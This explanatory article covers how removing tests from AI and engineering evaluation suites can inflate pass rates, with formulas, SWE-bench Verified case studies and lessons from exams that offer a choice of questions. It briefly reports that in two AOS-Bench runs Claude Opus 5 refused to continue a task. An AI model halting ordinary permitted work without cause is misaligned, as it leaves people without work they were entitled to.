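# Removing inapplicable tests from evaluation suites, and whether it inflates results

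## Evaluation suites and why tests are removed from them

An evaluation suite is a fixed collection of tests whose results are reported together, usually as a single percentage. Engineers use suites to check whether compilers and network equipment meet written standards, schools use them as examinations, and AI researchers use suites called benchmarks to compare language models. Few suites fit every system, because some tests concern functions the product lacks, some cannot run on the tester's machines, and some contain mistakes. Evaluators often remove such tests before computing the result. This practice, called tailoring, adapts the suite to one system. It can make the score more accurate, but it can also raise the score without improving its accuracy.

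### Tests, runs and pass rates

A test is one task or question with its own pass or fail result. It has an input, such as a faulty program and a request to repair it, and a success criterion, which a grader applies to the answer. The grader may be a person, a short program or another language model. A run is one attempt by a system at one test. Evaluators often run the same test several times because a language model's output varies between attempts.

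Organisations use different words for tests and runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, calls a test a "task" and a run a "trial". NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by a network of evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, also uses "trial", but it uses "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations rather than one attempt. The field has not yet agreed on standard terms. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the American standards institute, invited comments on which terms evaluators should standardise.

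The pass rate is the number of tests passed divided by the number of tests counted. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, point out that AI evaluations almost always report an average of this kind, which treats every question as equally informative. Readers can't tell from the pass rate whether any tests were removed. A rate of 95% could be 19 passes out of 20 or 190 out of 200, and in either case the suite could have started with 300 tests.

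Evaluators run the same suite on many systems to compare them. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), the word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where it meant a physical mark from which surveyors measured elevations. The mark was useful only if it stayed in place. Similarly, *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) describes a benchmark as keeping the task definitions, inputs, reference answers and scoring function the same while the model or agent under test changes. Evaluators can therefore write the tests once, run them on each new model or product version, and interpret a change in the score as a change in the system.

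That reading holds only if both systems took the same tests. The NAAIMES guide allows evaluators to give each model the prompts that suit it best when they want to know the most it can do, as long as they grade all models by the same criteria. Removing tests is a different kind of adaptation because it changes which tests enter the average. If one system's 90% covers 300 tests and another's covers 240 of them, the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

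### Four reasons for removing a test

Evaluators remove tests for four main reasons: the system lacks the feature being tested, the tester's equipment cannot run the test, the test is defective, or something spoiled a single run.

A test is inapplicable when it checks something that the system does not claim, and is not required, to do. For example, a scanning test is inapplicable to a printer sold without a scanner, which would fail it in any laboratory. Deciding whether a test is inapplicable can be difficult, and AI research has few clear cases. *AnyAct* (2026) comes close. It studies agents that operate desktop software partly through tool servers, which are programs that give an agent direct commands for an application. The study used OSWorld, a suite of computer tasks, but kept only the 198 tasks in the seven applications that its tool servers covered. It left out tasks for the Chrome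 browser, for the operating system and for work across several applications. It removed no tasks within the seven applications, and kept 21 that were labelled infeasible. Tasks were therefore excluded because the tools did not cover them, not because they were difficult. Even so, browser tasks are ordinary computer work, and a reader who wants to know how well an agent handles a whole desktop would want them included.

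Testers sometimes remove tests because they lack the equipment to run them. *SkillsInjector* (2026) removed 18 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, a suite for AI agents, because they could not be reproduced offline on the authors' own infrastructure. Some tasks would not build without outside software sources that could not be reached reliably. Others needed live services while they ran, such as paid interfaces or remote graphics processors. These reasons are unrelated to whether the agents could have done the tasks, and a laboratory with better connections might have run all 87.

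Researchers also remove tests because of other practical limits. *SkillJuror* (2026) excluded six of 88 tasks before its main comparison. One was a file-sorting task whose baseline version exceeded 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) and would have dominated the study's cost estimates. Such limits differ between laboratories, so two papers can name the same suite but report on different parts of it.

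A defective test rejects correct answers, accepts wrong ones, or cannot be passed as written. Anthropic's guide gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a suite of technical tasks for agents. The task is to write a script, but the instructions don't specify a file path, and the grader checks for the script at only one path. An agent can write a correct script, save it somewhere else and fail. Because the fault is in the test, it distorts the result of any system that attempts it, except one that happens to guess the path.

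Defective tests are easy to confuse with difficult ones. Anthropic advises that when a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is most often broken. Low scores alone are weak evidence when the attempts are few. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agent systems on computer tasks. On 16 tasks, at least one system scored zero when it worked on the task alone, usually over three attempts. Another system solved 12 of those 16, so removing those 12 as broken would have erased real failures.

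A spoiled run is an attempt cut short by an accident, such as the test machine losing power. The system may have the required feature, the laboratory may have the equipment, and the test may be sound, so the evaluator can often repeat the run. If nobody repeats it, the test may be left out of the count for that system alone. In the AOS-Bench study, 36 of 1,345 runs ended before grading. Start-up errors, lost connections to the model and a failed software installation accounted for 34 of them. In the other two, Claude Opus 5 refused to continue. Zhu and colleagues scored none of the 36, but the refusals fit poorly with the accidents because the system's own behavior ended those runs.

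### Removals with more than one cause

Test records do not always distinguish between these reasons. DejaGnu, the GNU project's program for running software test suites, marks a test UNSUPPORTED when an operating system or compiler does not implement an optional feature. According to its manual, DejaGnu uses the same label when the testing environment lacks basic support for running the test. The manual's example is a test of `gethostname`, a function that returns a computer's name, on a circuit board that runs only a minimal start-up program. If the evaluator is testing a compiler, the board is part of the test equipment, and its limits are not evidence about the compiler. A reader who sees only a count of UNSUPPORTED results cannot tell whether the software being tested lacks a feature or the test equipment is inadequate.

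An older edition of the GNU manual explains that the POSIX standard for test methods requires every check to produce a result code. A check that did not run must appear in the output as UNRESOLVED rather than be left out, though the label may not show why it did not run.

Exclusion lists in AI papers also mix causes. *SkillFlow* (2025) used one procedure to exclude tasks if the sandbox (the isolated computer in which a task runs) failed to start, if the grader failed intermittently even on the reference solution, or if the task needed more resources than the sandbox allowed. A sandbox failure or a shortage of resources may reflect the laboratory's setup more than the task, whereas an unreliable grader is usually a weakness of the test. *SkillFlow* decided on exclusions during pilot runs, while *SkillsInjector* fixed its criteria before evaluation began. The timing matters because an evaluator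 who has already seen results can, even unintentionally, find more faults in the tests that a system failed.

AOS-Bench contains a fault that fits three of the four descriptions. The benchmark gives an agent a stream of tasks on one shared machine and compares its score with the same agent's score on each task alone. Many of the tasks came from older suites, where some graders ran in a separate environment that supplied pytest, a program for testing Python code. Zhu and colleagues lost that setting when they assembled the streams, so about twenty graders ran in the agent's workspace, which had no pytest. Some of them recorded a score of zero without examining anything. Zhu and colleagues found 153 of these false zeros, in ten tasks. The tests had been sound in their original suites, the testers broke them when assembling the streams, and the damage appeared only in some attempts.

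The usual safeguard, running each task's reference solution before admitting the task and checking that the grader gave full marks, missed most of this. Some reference solutions installed pytest, which the grader needed, so the check succeeded. When an agent then attempted the task without running the reference solution, the grader could not start. One task that had passed the check later produced 50 false zeros.

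Zhu and colleagues removed all ten tasks, including the attempts in which the grader had worked. They reasoned that if they kept those attempts, the comparison would depend on each side's luck with the grader. They removed an eleventh task because its grader, a language model, needed an access key that the sandbox did not provide. All 189 recorded scores for that task were zero, even where the agent had produced the required file.

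These exclusions changed a ranking of five agents on the heavier workloads. The ranking compared how many points each agent lost when it moved from single tasks to a stream. With all tasks counted, Kimi-K3 had the second-smallest loss, at 19.9 points. With the 11 tasks removed, its loss was almost the same, at 19.3 points, but it fell to fourth place. GLM-5.3 rose to second with a loss of 15.7 points, more than four points smaller than before. The new ranking is cleaner but covers fewer tasks, and the authors note that removing tasks does not recover what the agents would have scored on them with a working grader.

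Testers sometimes keep defective tests, which can make reported scores too low. Three other AOS-Bench tasks shared a single output file, so no two of them could pass in the same stream, and in 75 attempts no two did. The authors kept the tasks and disclosed the fault, which by their estimate lowered each system's score on the medium workloads by at least 3.9 to 6.4 points.

### Coverage and worst-case score

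A pass rate can leave out a lot of information. Suppose an evaluator removes 20 tests from a suite of 100 and runs the remaining 80, and the system passes 78.

The pass rate is 78 divided by 80, or 97.5%. Coverage, the share of the original tests that were counted, is 80 divided by 100, or 80%. The worst-case score counts every removed test as a failure, which gives 78 divided by 100, or 78%. Readers can calculate the same three figures for any suite whose evaluator discloses the original number of tests.

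Coverage near that of the invented suite is not unusual in published work. *SkillsInjector* counted 69 of 87 SkillsBench tasks, or 79%. Zhu and colleagues counted 87 of the 100 task places in their medium workloads and 79 of the 100 in their heavy ones.

The worst-case score is a lower bound, not an estimate, and how seriously to take it depends on why the 20 tests were removed. If they all concern a feature that the system lacks, 78% fairly describes how much of the suite the system can handle, though it is harsh as a judgment of a product that nobody expected to have the feature. If the tester lacked the equipment to run them, the system might have passed anywhere from none to all 20. If the tests were defective, counting them as failures penalizes the system for someone else's mistake. If the runs were spoiled, the evaluator may be able to rerun the tests and replace the lower bound with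 an actual result.

### What counts as inflation

Readers seldom care about the particular tests in a suite. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, which people treat as evidence of a general property such as reasoning ability or safety. Whether that inference is justified is a question of validity, which the chapter treats as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test alone. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a suite, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator who reports a single percentage may mean either. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance,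 acknowledge what they leave out, and keep their claims within that definition.

A report could describe the invented result of 97.5% in several ways. "The system passed 97.5% of the 80 tests we ran" is true whatever the reason for the removals. "The system passed 97.5% of the tests for the features it offers" is true only if the 20 missing tests all concern features it does not offer. Readers could take "The system scored 97.5% on the suite" to refer to all 100 tests. If the system would have failed the other 20, its pass rate on all 100 is 78%, and the report overstates it by 19.5 percentage points.

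Inflation is the amount by which a reported pass rate exceeds the rate the system would achieve, on sound tests and unspoiled runs, across everything the report claims to cover. The same removal may therefore be harmless or misleading, depending on what the report claims.

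## What removal does to a pass rate

How much the pass rate inflates depends on how many tests the evaluator removed and how the system would have done on them. An evaluator may remove a quarter of a suite without changing a score, but can also change a ranking by removing a few tests that the system would have failed.

### The formula and its bounds

Let f be the share of the suite that the evaluator removes. Let k be the system's pass rate on the tests that remain, and d the rate at which it would pass the removed ones. The evaluator reports k. The pass rate on the whole suite is the average of k and d, weighted by the number of tests in each group:

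full-suite rate = (1 − f)k + fd

Subtracting this from the reported rate gives the difference between the two:

k − [(1 − f)k + fd] = f(k − d)

Suppose an evaluator removes 10% of a suite and the system passes 90% of the remaining tests. If the system would have passed half of the removed tests, the reported rate of 90% is 4 points higher than the full-suite rate. If it would have passed 90% of them, the two rates are equal. If it would have passed all of them, the reported rate is 1 point lower.

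When a pass rate is presented as covering the whole suite and the removed tests are sound, removing them inflates it by f(k − d). For a narrower claim, such as one about the features a product offers, the same formula applies to the tests within that scope.

Evaluators usually know f and k but not d, because nobody ran the removed tests. They can still calculate limits on the full-suite rate. If the system would have failed every removed test, d is 0 and the rate is (1 − f)k, which is the worst-case score. If it would have passed every one, d is 1 and the rate is (1 − f)k + f. The two limits differ by f, whatever the value of k.

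In the earlier invented example, where the system passed 78 of 80 tests and the evaluator had removed 20, the upper limit is 98%. The reported 97.5% could therefore be 19.5 points too high but at most half a point too low. The two possible errors are equal when a system passes half of the kept tests, and the imbalance grows as the score rises from there.

The formula also covers removals that an evaluator makes after seeing the results. Suppose a system passes 80 of 100 tests, and the evaluator removes ten of the 20 failures. The score rises to 80 of 90, or 88.9%, although the system has done nothing differently. Removing all 20 failures would raise it to 100%. Removing ten tests at random would, on average, take out eight passes and two failures, leaving the score at 80%.

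The worst-case score stays at 80% in every case where the evaluator removes only failures, because the number of passes and the size of the original suite don't change.

### Four versions of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks that AI developers have often used to compare their models. The research organisation Epoch AI describes the procedure in a publication also titled *SWE-bench Verified*. Each task comes from an issue report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of the issue, and edits the code. The grader then runs unit tests, which are short programs that check whether parts of the code work.

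In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported a score of 54.6% for the new model. The announcement disclosed that this excluded 23 tasks, or 4.6% of the suite, whose solutions could not run on OpenAI's infrastructure. It also gave a score of 52.1% with all 23 counted as failures. The formula gives the same 2.5-point difference, since 4.6% of 54.6 is 2.5. If GPT‑4.1 had passed all 23, its score would have been 56.7%.

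OpenAI listed the 23 tasks by name, so anyone with a setup that can run them could replace the bounds with an actual result. The tasks come from eight of the 12 projects, and seven of the tasks concern matplotlib, a plotting library.

The company left out the same 23 tasks when it released GPT-5 that August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported a score of 74.9%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) stated that all its runs on the suite used a fixed subset of 477 tasks. The list had been public since April, so the company probably did not choose the tasks by looking at GPT-5's failures. However, its explanation varied. The main text of the developer announcement says the solutions "did not reliably pass", and a footnote says the tasks "could not run". A solution that passes only some of the time may point to an unreliable grader rather than a task that cannot run.

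Readers can calculate a worst-case score, which neither GPT-5 announcement included. GPT-5 would have scored about 71.5% on the full suite if it had failed all 23 tasks, and about 76.1% if it had passed them all.

That range includes the score of a close competitor. Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its later releases used all 500. Epoch AI does not name Opus 4.1, but that model came out after 3.7 Sonnet. A score of 74.5% on 500 tasks is an average of 372.5 passes, while GPT-5's 74.9% on 477 tasks is about 357.3. (The fractions suggest that both companies averaged several runs.)

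GPT-5 would therefore need to pass at least 16 of the 23 missing tasks to stay ahead. If it passed 15, the two models would be tied within rounding. If it passed the missing tasks at its usual rate, it would pass about 17 and lead by two tasks in 500. OpenAI called the 74.9% a new state of the art, but whether GPT-5 beats Opus 4.1 depends on tasks that OpenAI did not count.

GPT-5's lead over OpenAI's earlier model, o3, is much safer because the gap is larger and the company scored both models on the same 477 tasks. It reported 69.1% for o3. Even if GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks and o3 had passed every one, GPT-5 would still lead by about 0.9 points on the full suite.

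Epoch AI excludes 16 of the suite's 500 tasks. It found that some tasks needed network access and others specified incompatible software versions. To check the effect, it took GPT-5 Mini's results from a public leaderboard that used all 500 tasks and recalculated the score without the 16. The score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%. These figures imply that GPT-5 Mini passed about ten of the 16, roughly the same rate as on the rest of the suite.

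Because one model's results may not hold for others, Epoch AI also calculated the largest possible effect of removing the 16 tasks, which is 3.2 points for a model that passes all the kept tasks and none of the removed ones. It considered an effect that large unlikely because at least one leaderboard run had solved 11 of the 16. Removal would raise the pass rate by 1 point for a model that passed those 11 and all the kept tasks.

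The bounds can also help explain why two organisations report different scores for the same model. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests AI models, used all 500 tasks and scored GPT-5 at 69.0%. This is about 2.5 points below the lowest score GPT-5 could have had in OpenAI's run if the removed tasks were counted, so at least that much of the gap must have another cause, such as chance variation between runs, the prompt, or the harness (the program through which a model reads files and runs commands). Vals AI used a simple harness with one tool, while OpenAI gave GPT-5 a prompt that emphasised checking its solutions thoroughly.

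Vals AI also reports results by how long tasks take, so we can calculate the effect of removing the long ones. GPT-5 passed 84% of the 194 tasks that take less than 15 minutes but only about 27% of the 45 that take more than an hour. Without those 45, its score would rise from 69.0% to 73.2%. Claude Opus 5 passed about 91% of the long tasks, so its score would rise only from 97.0% to 97.6%. Removing the same tasks for both models would therefore shrink the gap between them from 28 points to about 24.

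### Removal and sampling error

Pass rates also contain sampling error. If the tests in a suite are a random sample from a population of similar tests, another sample of the same size would give a slightly different pass rate. The usual estimate of the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tests. About 95% of samples give a pass rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate.

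The table compares this margin with the largest inflation that removal could cause. The last row shows a hypothetical system that scores 97% on 477 tasks.

| System | Tests counted | Pass rate | Range on all 500 tests | Largest possible inflation | 95% sampling margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 477 | 54.6% | 52.1% to 56.7% | 2.5 points | ±4.5 points |
| GPT-5 Mini | 484 | 59.8% | 57.9% to 61.1% | 1.9 points | ±4.4 points |
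| GPT-5 | 477 | 74.9% | 71.5% to 76.1% | 3.4 points | ±3.9 points |
| Invented system | 477 | 97.0% | 92.5% to 97.1% | 4.5 points | ±1.5 points |

For GPT-4.1, sampling error was a larger concern than removal. But the possible inflation grows in proportion to the score, while the sampling margin shrinks as the score approaches 100%. For the invented system, removal could affect the score three times as much as sampling error.

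With ten times as many tasks, GPT-5's sampling margin would fall to about 1.2 points, but the largest possible inflation would stay at 3.4 points if the evaluator still removed 4.6% of the tasks. Removing hard tests also always raises the score, while sampling error can move it in either direction.

The margins are a reason not to read much into the 0.4-point difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. If the two scores came from independent samples, the margin on the difference would be about 5.5 points. Comparing two models on the same tasks is usually more precise, because an unusually hard task affects both. Someone who only wants to know which model passed more of these 500 tasks can ignore sampling error from the choice of tasks, but not the 23 missing results.

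### Why the same removals matter more near 97%

As of September 1, 2026, the leading scores on Vals AI's leaderboard were 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, 96.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All three scores cover the full 500 tasks. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the suite because performance has saturated, and Epoch AI labels the suite "Flawed" because of faults discussed in a later section.

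Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0% means it passed 485 tasks and failed 15. OpenAI's list of 23 omitted tasks is long enough to include all 15 failures. The model's score on the remaining 477 tasks would be 100% if the list included every failure and 96.9% if it included none. Epoch AI's shorter list of 16 could also include every failure.

Removing tests can change rankings just as easily. Only four tasks separate first place from third. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 481 tasks, so an evaluator who left out five of its 19 failures could report 481 of 495, or 97.2%, and place it first. In 2025, removing five of o3's failures would have raised its score by less than a point, too little to close its 5.8-point gap with GPT-5.

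The remaining failures at this level are also less likely to be a random selection. A task that nearly every strong model fails is probably either defective or very hard, and removing the hard ones would eliminate most of what the suite can still measure.

### Comparing systems that took different tests

When two evaluators remove different tests, the better system can appear to be the worse one. Suppose a suite has 60 easy tests and 40 hard ones. System A passes 90% of the easy tests and 50% of the hard ones, while System B passes 80% and 40%. One evaluator runs A on the whole suite, and it scores 74%. The other removes 30 of the hard tests before running B, which then passes 52 of 70, or 74.3%, and ranks above A in a table of pass rates.

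The simplest remedy is to rescore both systems on the tests they have in common. If A passes five of the ten hard tests that B took, it passes 59 of the 70 shared tests, or 84.3%, which puts it ten points ahead of B. This requires the result of each test, which nobody can recover from a percentage.

Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in test records from Microsoft's AI agent for Excel. In *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks*, they looked for small groups of tasks that could predict an agent's score on a much larger suite. A full run took about four hours and cost roughly $1,000. The records had many gaps because of partial runs, skipped tasks and changes in how Microsoft stored results. The researchers warned that a difference in scores between two versions of the agent could therefore reflect which tasks had run and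 how hard they were.

Vasilescu and colleagues tested whether it helped to choose tasks that covered many kinds of spreadsheet work. They repeated their analysis on the 715 tasks for which 99 recorded runs had complete results. On these common tasks, the method predicted full scores better than a matched random choice under all three of their validation schemes. On the larger set of records, where they filled each gap with the task's average result, the advantage did not appear at every setting. Using only the common tasks made the comparison cleaner but the data less varied, since the 99 runs covered only 46 distinct versions of the agent.

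The set of common tests also shrinks as more systems enter the comparison. The SWE-bench Verified subsets of 477, 484 and 489 tasks exclude 23, 16 and 11 tasks. If these exclusion lists do not overlap, 450 tasks remain in common. With dozens of evaluators and longer lists, few might remain. Rescoring also can't show how systems would do on tests that every evaluator removed. If they all dropped the hardest tests, every system's score on the common tests would be too high.

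### Random and non-random gaps

Statisticians classify missing data by its cause. *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* gives the standard definitions, from Little and Rubin. Let Y be the complete table of results, including unobserved ones, and let M be a table that marks which results are missing.

- Data are missing completely at random when P(M | Y) = P(M), meaning that the pattern of gaps does not depend on any result. A power failure that interrupts an arbitrary set of tests is an example.
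- Data are missing at random when P(M | Y) = P(M | Y_obs), meaning that the gaps depend only on results that appear in the data. This happens when an evaluator skips the advanced tests in a category after the system fails the basic ones.
- Data are missing not at random when the gaps depend on the missing results themselves. An evaluator who leaves out tests because the system failed them creates this kind of gap.

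If results are missing completely at random, k and d are equal on average, so removal makes the score less precise but does not bias it. Data that are missing at random can bias a simple pass rate. In the example of the skipped advanced tests, the evaluator drops hard tests in the categories where the system is weak. A statistical model can correct for this because the failures on the basic tests are still in the record.

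When data are missing not at random, the recorded results alone are not enough to correct for the missing ones. This also applies when an evaluator sees every result and then removes failures, because the removed results are missing for readers of the published score, and they are missing because they were failures.

Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, developed a way to rank language systems when some scores are missing. They use each system's rank on a task instead of its raw score. If a system has no result for a task, they consider every position it could have taken. Suppose system 1 beat system 2 and nobody tested system 3. System 3 could have come first, second or third. It would beat system 1 in one of these three cases and system 2 in two of them, so it gets one third of a win over system 1 and two thirds of a win over system 2. They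 then add up these wins over all tasks.

The researchers tested the method by deleting scores at random from established benchmarks and comparing the new ranking with the one from the complete data. Their method preserved the original order better than averaging the remaining scores, by more than 10 points in rank correlation. On four benchmarks, the two methods produced rankings with a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

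Random deletion is the easiest case, however. Himmi and colleagues list high running costs, private data and data cleaning among the reasons for missing scores, and these may be related to performance. Their method gives an untested system a middling position on average, so a developer whose system would come last on a task would do better not to submit a result. The method makes good use of the available scores, but it does not detect or penalise selective reporting.

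### What item response theory can repair

Item response theory takes a different approach by estimating the ability of each system and the difficulty of each test together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that a system with ability θ passes a test of difficulty b is

P(pass) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of passing. A system with an ability of 1 passes about 88% of tests with a difficulty of −1 and 50% of tests with a difficulty of 1. Two equally able systems could therefore have pass rates of 88% and 50% if one took the easy tests and the other took the hard ones. The estimates depend on overlap in the data. If no system took both groups of tests and the groups shared no tests, an evaluator could not tell whether the scores differed because of the tests or the systems.

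The method can therefore correct for differences in difficulty, which a simple pass rate can't do, but it does not correct for every kind of removal. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that standard versions assume one ordering of models across all tests, so a model with higher overall ability must have a higher predicted chance of passing every test. But actual models can differ in which questions suit them. The paper's alternative gives each model and each question a position in a shared space, and raises the predicted chance of success when the two are close.

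This assumption leads to wrong predictions when evaluators remove tests for features that a system lacks. Suppose a language model has an ability of 1 but can't process images, and its developer removes the image questions, which have an average difficulty of 0. The Rasch model would predict that the language model passes about 73% of them, but it would pass almost none. The prediction is too high because it is based on results from text questions, which don't measure how well the language model handles images.

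Timed exams raise a similar problem. *Modeling Not-Reached Items in Cognitive Diagnostic Assessments* cites research in which estimates became biased whether analysts ignored unanswered questions or marked them wrong. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* explains why ignoring them can favour the student, using the example of one who works too slowly and reaches only 10 of 20 questions. Her extra time on those 10 improves her answers, so an estimate that ignores the rest overstates what she could have done at the required pace. An AI agent that spent its whole budget on half of a suite would gain in the same way if the tests it didn't reach were removed.

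### Lessons from examinations that offer a choice

Many school examinations let students tailor the test to themselves by choosing which questions to answer, and researchers have studied the consequences for decades. Wainer, Wang and Thissen (1991), in *How Well Can We Equate Test Forms That Are Constructed by Examinees?*, observed that choice produces several different examinations, each with its own difficulty. An early American Advanced Placement chemistry examination asked students to answer three questions out of five, which allows ten combinations. Examiners normally adjust scores when students take different versions of a test, which is called equating. The usual equating procedures do not strictly apply when students create the versions themselves, so the researchers explored an adjustment that used item response theory.

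Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018), in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*, describe two conditions under which the ordinary model still works. Students must be unable to tell which questions they are likely to answer correctly, and strong and weak students must not differ in whether they prefer easy or hard questions. The same conditions apply to AI evaluations, with the evaluator in the student's place. An evaluator who has seen the results completely violates the first condition.

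Wang, Wainer and Thissen tested these assumptions in an experiment that Pena and colleagues describe. They asked 225 students which question in each pair they would rather answer, then required them to answer both. In one pair, only 20% of students preferred question 12, which was much harder than question 11. Those students did far better on question 11. The students who preferred question 11 did better than them on both questions. Stronger students were apparently better at recognising the easier question, so the choices depended on ability.

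*On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams* (Thissen, Wainer and Wang, 1993), an earlier report on an experiment of the same design, concluded that a test can fairly offer a choice of questions only when the choice is unnecessary. *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items* (Patterson, 2013) reviews the reasoning behind this view. If the questions differ in difficulty, a fair examiner must adjust the scores to remove the advantage of choosing an easy one. After that adjustment, students have nothing to gain from choosing.

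Simulations give an idea of what happens when the assumptions fail. Pena and colleagues report a study by Bradlow and Thomas with 5,000 simulated students, 50 compulsory questions and 75 pairs of optional ones. When students could tell which questions they would answer correctly, the standard model underestimated the difficulty of the compulsory questions, and that of the optional ones even more. Questions look easier than they are when the students who would get them wrong avoid them. When able and less able students chose questions of different difficulty, the model made hard questions seem harder and easy questions seem easier. Patterson's simulations gave good estimates when students chose at random and poor ones when their choice depended on ability.

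Pena and colleagues try to recover some of the lost information from students' choices. Their model uses which questions students tend to choose together as evidence of difficulty. In simulations where 1,000 students each chose 20 of 50 questions, it estimated difficulty more accurately than the standard model. This approach needs separate choices from many people, which a single list of exclusions from one AI developer would not provide.

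Letting students choose their essay topics has defenders, and its effects are often modest. Patterson cites an experiment in which students chose one of two topics but wrote on both. Between 61% and 92%, depending on the topic, chose the one that earned them the higher mark. In another study, students who chose their topic scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher than students assigned to the same topic. These students chose before they wrote anything, and some chose badly. An evaluator who removes failures after a run already knows the results, so these figures probably understate how much such removal can raise a pass rate.

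Whether a choice is legitimate also depends on what the exam is supposed to measure. Patterson argues that students might reasonably choose between historical periods if the exam is meant to assess general skills in historical analysis. But a medical licensing board probably should not let candidates choose between stitching wounds and drawing blood, because doctors need to do both. In *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, Wainer and Thissen (1994) take the stricter position that choice has no place in standardised testing unless whatever governs the choice is irrelevant to the skill being measured. Linn, Betebenner and Wheeler (1998) accepted that choice may be justified in *Problem choice by test takers*, a study of Oregon's state assessment. However, they found that scores differed depending on which problem students chose, and advised adjusting the scores before using them for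 important decisions.

Wainer and Thissen did not rule out exams that let students choose questions, but they required extra data from motivated students who had not chosen their own. AI evaluators can collect similar data by running the removed tests on other systems, as Epoch AI did when it used leaderboard results for the 16 tasks it excluded. This data shows how hard the tests are in general, but not how a particular system would have done on them, especially if its developer removed them because of a weakness that other systems do not share.

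## Deciding that a test does not apply

When an evaluator removes a test as inapplicable, the system's failure on it no longer counts. Often that is fair, as with the scanning test for a printer that has no scanner. But the label is also convenient for a test that the system failed. Evaluators can check whether it fits by answering four questions:

1. What does the report claim about the system?
2. What must a system do to pass the test?
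3. Does the system lack the feature, or does it have the feature and fail?
4. Would users expect the system to have it?

A test is inapplicable only if the system lacks the feature it tests and neither the report's claims nor users' reasonable expectations include that feature. Each of these three conditions takes some judgment to assess, so an evaluator can use any of them to pass off a failure as an inapplicable test.

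### An example: agents that cannot drag

In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI agents on MiniWeb, a collection of 65 imitation websites with 369 tasks. They graded each skill in a task separately. Every agent's weakest group of skills was dragging and similar gestures, such as drawing a signature or moving a map. Fara-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B passed none of the dragging tests.

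Whether a test applies depends first on what the report claims. Dragging tests apply to a claim that an agent "can use websites", but not to a claim that it fills in text forms. After seeing the agent fail the dragging tests, a developer could remove them and narrow the claim to text forms. The new report would be accurate, but advertising that described an agent that uses websites would still mislead buyers. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a "reasoning" benchmark that contains only arithmetic word problems. Evaluators can produce the same mismatch by removing all the other tests from a broader reasoning suite and keeping its name.

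The next step is to check what each test requires, because its label can be wrong. Pham-Dinh and colleagues put sliders in the dragging group, but MiniWeb's sliders also accept a click on the track. In the examples the researchers generated to train their agent, 73 of 74 slider exercises used clicks. An agent that cannot drag might therefore pass some of the "dragging" tests, so removing the whole group could exclude tests that apply to it.

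Labels can also mislead about whole suites. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, which is supposed to measure social bias, were more similar to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A developer who skipped BBQ-accuracy because bias was irrelevant to a product might be skipping a reasoning test.

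The two agents that failed every dragging test differ on the third question. Fara-7B has no drag command, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B has one and still failed. Their scores are identical, so an evaluator has to check which commands each agent can issue. If the developer of UI-TARS-1.5-7B removed the tests because "dragging is not supported", it would be relabelling a failure as a missing feature. Even one pass on a test that requires dragging would show that an agent has the feature in some form. Protocol testers reduce this problem by having suppliers declare a product's features before testing.

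Fara-7B lacks a command for dragging, but that alone does not make the tests inapplicable. Someone who asks a web agent to sign a delivery form would expect it to draw a signature, and the agent fails them whether the command is missing or broken. Pham-Dinh and colleagues kept Fara-7B's score of zero in their results and explained its cause. A developer who wanted to remove the tests could argue that few users need dragging, so the evaluator should check that claim against evidence, such as the product's advertising or records of what users ask it to do.

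### Image questions and text-only models

About 14% of the 2,500 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam require image input. A model that accepts only text would have to guess the answers. Those questions are inapplicable if the report claims only that the model handles text and its users don't expect it to read images.

GPT-4o accepts both text and images, so its results show what happens when an evaluator removes questions that a model can attempt. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the suite, reports that GPT-4o scored 2.3% on the text questions and gives its full-set scores by subject. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, by Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, lists each subject's share of the questions. Weighting the scores by those shares gives about 2.7% overall, so removing the image questions lowered GPT-4o's score slightly.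 The formula from the previous section implies that it passed roughly 5% of the image questions.

For Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the same calculation gives about 6.5% on the full exam, compared with 6.6% on the text questions. Image questions were evidently not much harder for models that could process images. These early scores are low, so a few answers could change the comparison.

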